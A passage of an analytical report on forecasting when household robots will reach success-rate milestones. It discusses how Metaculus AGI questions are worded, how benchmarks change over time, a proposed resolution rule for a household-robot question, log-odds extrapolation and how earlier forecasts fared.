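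The main disagreement is whether the remaining problems share a common cause. If most failures come from poor understanding of the physical world, one better model could fix many of them at once. The sharp rise since September suggests this, as does Playground's finding that the leader's odds on precision tasks grew 21-fold in three months after a year without measurable progress. But a better model wouldn't stop a finger motor from overheating. The Hindustan Times article points out that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and such durability usually improves through use and redesign. It seems more likely that robots will improve suddenly and then spread slowly into homes than that both will happen at once.

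The percentage alone can't settle the dispute, because a success rate can cross 75 percent by rising two points a month or by jumping from 40 to 80. Robots may also come into wide use without crossing that threshold. According to the Hindustan Times article, they are likely to start with low-value, undemanding work, perhaps in homes, and a machine that reliably did three dull chores might sell well while failing at almost everything else. Such a mismatch is plausible given that no measured threshold was crossed in the month ChatGPT was released.

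### What remains unmeasured

No public test appears to have drawn its tasks at random from a broad list of everyday work. Real-robot tests have far too few tasks to sample such a list; Robocurve uses six and RoboDojo uses 18. RoboArena and RoboColosseum cover many more situations, but their evaluators choose the tasks, so they don't cover a fixed population of tasks.

Nobody can yet say in what share of homes a robot would complete 80 percent of what its owner asks. Applying Wang Xingxing's double formula requires measuring a robot's success rate in each of many homes. Etukuru and colleagues tested robots in enough homes to make a start, but only on five rehearsed tasks. The tests with more varied tasks took place on laboratory tables, in simulators or in one kitchen.

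No one has publicly tested the second half of Wang He's August definition either, that people without professional skills can adapt the robot to their own setting with little further training. In the studies above, researchers wrote the hints, recorded the demonstrations and adjusted the controls. Such adjustments can matter a lot, as Robocurve's bottles show, and a family that bought a robot couldn't be expected to make them.

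Most of the scores also don't measure speed. The team that tested Astra on eight robots has built a prototype benchmark in which the world keeps moving while the model computes its next action. Its tasks are based on what people need, and it provides no demonstrations of them. In early trials, Astra acted on outdated observations, struggled with unfamiliar mechanisms, and sometimes finished a step but left the refrigerator open. The prototype runs in simulation, so it can't replace visits to real homes, but its rules are closer to the founders' milestone than those of any benchmark on which a robot has scored 80 percent.

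## Turning the milestone into a forecasting question

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules by which a judge settles it as yes or no. They have to cover every decision that Wang He's forecast leaves open, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

The wording of a milestone can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to work, was 2116. Asking about the same definition in different ways shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years. Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, but these figures come from the published survey.

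### Metaculus' two questions on general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus has two well-known questions with percentages in their criteria. One is about "weakly general" AI, and the other, harder one is about the "first general AI system". Each requires a single system with four abilities.

| Ability | Weakly general AI, early wording | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a 2-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it |
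| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to) | At least 90% on average across the subjects of MMLU |
| Problem-solving | 75th percentile of students on the SAT maths section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting one answer per problem |
| Action | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

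The left column follows Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The right column follows *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the harder question on the prediction market Manifold. The copy requires a 90 percent average on MMLU and at least 75 percent in every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the text as of March 2026, has only the average, so Metaculus seems to have dropped the minimum. This makes the criterion noticeably easier, because a system could average exactly 90 percent by scoring 95 percent in 51 subjects and 47.5 percent in the other six.

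The easier question shows that exact percentages can still leave room for dispute. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had reportedly met three of the four criteria and only the Atari game remained. But the question requires one system to meet all four, and he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

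Two of the three are also doubtful on their own. Metaculus' administrators took the Loebner standard to mean tough questioning by reasonably well-informed judges, which is a harder test than the five-minute conversations GPT-4.5 had with ordinary participants. A model trained on much of the internet has also probably seen more than ten SAT exams. Its developer would have to search the training data to find out, and has little reason to do that for a forecasting question.

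Under the criteria, a developer can settle either question with a "confident credible statement" that its system qualifies. This avoids the need for a test, but it lets a company with a financial interest decide. In the early wording of the easier question, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on disputes. A bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* refused to bet under a similar rule because "industry experts" would be biased. The model car task has a different problem, because one successful demonstration is enough, however many attempts failed before it.

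Forecasts on these questions therefore combine a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about who will demonstrate it. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had a median forecast of April 2027 in a copy from August 2025, with the middle half of forecasts between January 2026 and June 2030. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was July 2032 in August 2025 and September 2032 in Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026.

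### 80 percent success at 8-hour tasks

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), used a threshold of 80 percent success at tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, which is closer to Wang He's. Specifying both the success rate and the task length matters because a model's 50 and 80 percent horizons can be far apart.

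METR's measurements allow a rough estimate of the date. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes in December 2025. Reaching 8 hours takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂(480/27)). If the horizon doubles every four months, a model would reach 8 hours in spring 2027, and if it doubles every seven months, in spring 2028. gentic.news argues that a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos already shows faster progress on this horizon than superforecasters had expected by the end of 2026. That favours the earlier date only weakly, because it is one result for one model.

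Such a result would be hard to confirm with METR's present tasks. If the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.5, a model with an 80 percent horizon of 8 hours would have a 50 percent horizon of more than 80 hours. METR has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so it would have little data on where the model starts to fail. It would probably need a new set of tasks, and the forecasting question would need a rule for switching to them.

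### Why questions get stuck

Often nobody runs the test that would resolve the question. The Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, was last held in 2019, but forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) gave a median date of 2031, and the question eventually resolved as "Ambiguous". On Manifold, a trader sold his shares in a market on human-level AI because somebody would have to bother to set up the required Turing test. He also expected developers to keep their best models from passing as human, which could delay an answer for years after AI had the ability.

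Robot tests are less likely to be run because they cost more. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few leaderboards that anyone keeps up to date. PolaRiS, for example, predicts real-world performance well, but its makers tested only the policies they chose when writing their paper. A question that depended on PolaRiS could stay unresolved even if a much better robot appeared the next year.

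Benchmarks also change while a question is open. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as top scores get too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. Testers then revise or replace these benchmarks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured how one such revision changed a trend. He compared the results of seven models on the old and new versions of METR's task suite and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, so when the horizon doubled on the old version, it rose about 2.3-fold on the new one. The revision alone would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 5.8 months.

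The size of that correction is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which would turn seven months into between 5.0 and 6.9 months. Costa's method also treats the old measurements as exact. He estimates that detecting a 10 percent change of scale would require testing about 31 models on both versions. For a robot benchmark, the organisers could keep several old robots working and run them on each new version.

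Costa recommends that every dated forecast report six things: the exact target, the benchmark's version and its link to earlier versions, the full system and its computing budget, the data that connect progress to the outcome, how far the sources depend on one another, and a plan for checking the method against later results. Dependence between sources matters because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit came from one METR programme, so any bias in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results and any trend fitted to them.

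A system can also meet a threshold in a way the question's author didn't intend. A developer could fine-tune one model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, which would arguably meet the single-system requirement without making the model more general. A question that doesn't specify a harness can also have two defensible answers. With different harnesses, GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent from ARC Prize, which fall on opposite sides of an 80 percent threshold.

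Banning special help solves only part of this problem. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes a prediction, with 80 percent confidence, that AI would play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, without special fine-tuning and with only a generic harness. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in about 112,000 steps. The rule on help is clear, but a judge would still need to know how well a typical ten-year-old plays. The forecaster also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which is convenient but means AI systems are judging predictions about AI.

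### A question for household robots

The following question turns Wang He's milestone into something a judge can settle. It uses 75 percent, the middle of his range.

> Will a robot complete more than 75 percent of unseen household tasks in unfamiliar homes, in a qualifying test that ends by 31 December 2028?
>
> - **Task source.** The question's author draws up at least 1,000 tasks from time-use surveys, keeping only those that adults can do without special learning. Each task's weight is its share of household working time. When the question opens, the author publishes the method and a digital fingerprint of the list, and gives the tester the list under seal.
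> - **Novelty rule.** The developer freezes the whole system before the tester opens the list. The tester removes every task for which the developer deliberately collected data or adjusted the system, and publishes the removed tasks' share of the total weight. If that share is more than half, the test doesn't qualify. No part of the system may be trained on data from the test homes.
> - **Permitted help.** The robot may tour each home by itself for up to 30 minutes and keep the map. A person who has never operated it then gives one instruction per task in ordinary words. She may answer the robot's questions about what she wants, but not about how to do it. Nobody demonstrates, coaches, changes a setting or controls the robot remotely. The system's model weights don't change during the test.
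> - **Scoring.** An attempt succeeds if the robot finishes the whole task within three times as long as a person needs in the same home. It fails if the robot causes an injury, breaks something, leaves a lasting stain or leaves a door unlocked. Every attempt that begins counts, and no task gets a second attempt.
> - **Sample size.** The tester draws 36 homes at random and eight tasks for each, choosing tasks with probabilities equal to their weights.
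> - **Threshold.** A robot passes if the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent interval, calculated from the 36 home success rates, is above 75 percent, and if it completes at least four of its eight tasks in at least 33 homes.
> - **Judge.** An organisation with no financial interest in robotics runs the test. Two people who don't know who made the robot score each recording, and a third settles disagreements. Three referees, named when the question opens, rule on disputes about the criteria by majority vote.
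> - **Deadline.** The last attempt takes place by 31 December 2028, and the tester publishes every result by 31 March 2029. Each developer may enter one system every six months. The question resolves as yes if any robot passes, and as no if qualifying tests take place but no robot passes.
> - **Fallback.** If nobody runs a qualifying test, the platform cancels the question and scores no forecasts on it. A separate question, "Will anyone run a qualifying test by 31 December 2028?", resolves as no. Company statements and videos settle neither question.

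The list stays sealed because developers could otherwise collect data for every task on it, and the novelty rule would then leave nothing to test. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, lets anyone check later that the author didn't alter the list.

The interval makes the pass mark higher than it looks. If attempts in the same home have a correlation of 0.1, a robot needs about 231 successes in 288 attempts, or 80 percent. A robot with a true success rate of 85 percent would very probably pass, while one with a true rate of 80 percent would pass about half the time. The limit on entries also matters, because a robot whose true rate is exactly 75 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing a single test but about a 19 percent chance of passing at least one of four.

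The condition for individual homes is a simple count because a statistical proof would require all 36 to pass, so one very odd home could decide the outcome.

The separate question keeps doubts about whether anyone will run the test apart from doubts about the robots. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that somebody runs the test, and a 60 percent chance that a robot passes if they do. If the question resolved as no when nobody ran the test, the right forecast would be 24 percent, and readers would mistake it for pessimism about robots. If the question is cancelled instead, the right forecast is 60 percent. That number is still biased, because people are more likely to pay for a test when they expect a robot to pass.

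Anyone who uses AI systems to make the forecast should check how they handle this condition. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on questions of the form "if X happens, will Y?", they did significantly worse.

The best way to make sure the test is run is to fund it in advance. The 36-home plan takes 288 hours of robot time, so two operators at $40 an hour each would cost about $23,000, not counting judges, travel and the robot. The BEHAVIOR challenge, which has a held-out test, is a precedent in simulation.

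### From a threshold to a date

A forecaster who knows today's success rate still has to estimate how long the rest will take. Extending a straight line through percentages works badly, because it eventually goes above 100. A common remedy is to convert the success rate p into log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds are 0 at 50 percent, positive above and negative below. They have no upper limit, so a straight-line trend in log-odds never predicts a score above 100 percent. Each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72. A system that starts at 50 percent and gains 1 a year reaches 73 percent after one year, 88 percent after two and 95 percent after three.

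| Change of threshold | Increase in log-odds | Extra time at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 80 percent | 0.54 | about 6 months |
| 80 to 90 percent | 0.81 | about 10 months |
| 90 to 99 percent | 2.40 | about 2.4 years |

The two ends of Wang He's range are therefore about half a year apart at this rate, which is less than the uncertainty in most of the founders' dates. More generally, if log-odds rise by r a year, the time to a threshold is

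t = (L at the threshold − L today) / r

The starting point can matter more than the threshold. Suppose the best robot's log-odds of completing an unseen household task rise by 1 a year. If it completes half of these tasks today, it reaches 75 percent in 13 months. If it completes 20 percent, it needs two and a half years. Since today's scores range from nearly zero to above 90 percent depending on the tasks, a forecaster first has to estimate how current robots would do on the question's list of tasks.

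Two measurements give only a rough estimate of the rate of improvement. Suppose robots complete 40 of 100 tasks one year and 60 of 100 the next. The log-odds of success rise by 0.81, and at that rate robots would reach 75 percent in about 10 months. But the 95 percent interval for the rise runs from roughly 0.24 to 1.38, so reaching 75 percent could take anywhere from 6 months to nearly 3 years. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about the starting point.

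Costa's audit offers modest support for using log-odds. He compared six models' scores on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds and 1.312 in plain percentages. A slope near 1 means that moving to the harder test lowered every model's log-odds score by roughly the same amount. With only six models, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, and Costa warns that it doesn't prove log-odds are the right scale.

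Even on the right scale, growth in the average can slow simply because a test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds at 90 percent of attempts on half the tasks and 10 percent on the other half, for an average of 50 percent. If the log-odds of every task rise by 1 a year, the average reaches only 60 percent after one year, because the easy tasks have little room to improve. The average takes 2.2 years to reach 75 percent, twice as long as the formula predicts from the average alone.

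Performance on some tasks may not improve at all. If a fifth of the tasks require a stronger hand than the robot has, the robot's score can't go above 80 percent until somebody builds one. Faulty tasks limit the score in a similar way.

Progress can also come in jumps. OpenAI's Astra got two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day with different harnesses, and their log-odds differ by 6.4. At a rate of 1 a year, that would be more than six years of progress, so a trend that mixed harnesses would give meaningless forecasts. New models also arrive as separate releases, so a delay of a few months at one company can mean that a threshold is reached after a deadline instead of before it.

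### Playground's projection

The forecast depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. When Playground published a projection in November 2026, the best language model could complete one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC. Playground calculated that this share would reach about nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the previous two years.

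Going from 10 to 90 percent adds 4.39 to the log-odds, and going from 10 to 25 percent adds 1.10. If these rates stayed constant, the model would pass the thresholds on the following dates.

| Threshold | Pace since September | Two-year pace |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | August 2027 | November 2029 |
| 80 percent | September 2027 | early 2030 |

Wang He's deadline falls between the two columns. The faster rate is based on less than three months of data, and roughly three quarters of the rise since August came in eight days, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points to Playground's index. At that rate, the leader's odds of outscoring the old model π0 double every five weeks. Over a full year, the odds would grow more than a thousandfold, compared with about fivefold at the older rate.

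Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their models for robot control. If so, they may have made the easy gains first, as often happens when developers turn to a neglected problem. If the fast pace lasts three more months and the old pace then returns, the model would complete about 43 percent of the tasks after a year. That seems a better central guess than either of Playground's figures, though the evidence doesn't rule out 25 or 90 percent.

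A higher success rate alone would produce the projected savings. Each attempt now costs about $11.50 and takes 3 minutes, but nine in ten fail, so a completed task costs $115 and takes 30 minutes. If nine in ten succeeded, a completed task would cost about $12 or $13, even with no change in the price or speed of an attempt. However, the projection is for a public benchmark whose tasks developers can practise, so a robot could succeed there well before one passes a test with a sealed task list in strangers' homes.

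### How earlier threshold forecasts fared

The best-known forecasting miss concerns MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. In August 2021, when the best model scored 6.9 percent, Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley paid forecasters to predict the top score for the following June. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that their combined forecast was 12.7 percent. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent just before the deadline, a level the forecasters had expected around 2025.

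The forecasters predicted a rise of 0.67 in log-odds, but the actual rise was 2.61, nearly four times as much. Part of Minerva's score came from a majority vote over many answers to each problem. With a single answer it scored 33.6 percent, which is still a rise in log-odds almost three times the predicted one. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, but by much less, predicting 57.1 percent when the best model reached about 67.6 percent.

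Forecasters on Metaculus have also moved their dates earlier. In February 2021, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave their forecast for weakly general AI as 2036. By August 2025, the median forecast was nine years earlier. The question is still open, so no one can score these forecasts yet. Forecasters may also have misjudged which criterion would take longest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it would be the Turing test, the only criterion with opponents trying to make the system fail. Three years later, Mollick counted only one criterion still unmet, a video game from 1984.

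Prominent people's predictions have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as missed, including that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has a fixed exam, a published scoring rule and a date. The site selects the most publicized claims, so its 20 percent hit rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Even without that selection, five cases would give a confidence interval of 4 to 62 percent.

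These cases suggest that people underestimate how fast developers raise a score on a fixed test and overestimate how fast AI changes ordinary work. Sarma and colleagues caution that the field has too few settled forecasts to measure how reliable its methods are. Forecasters could make either error on the household question, since it has a definite score but requires machines to work in homes their makers have never seen. A forecaster should therefore work through several growth rates, including the slow one, and give each a probability instead of choosing a single date.
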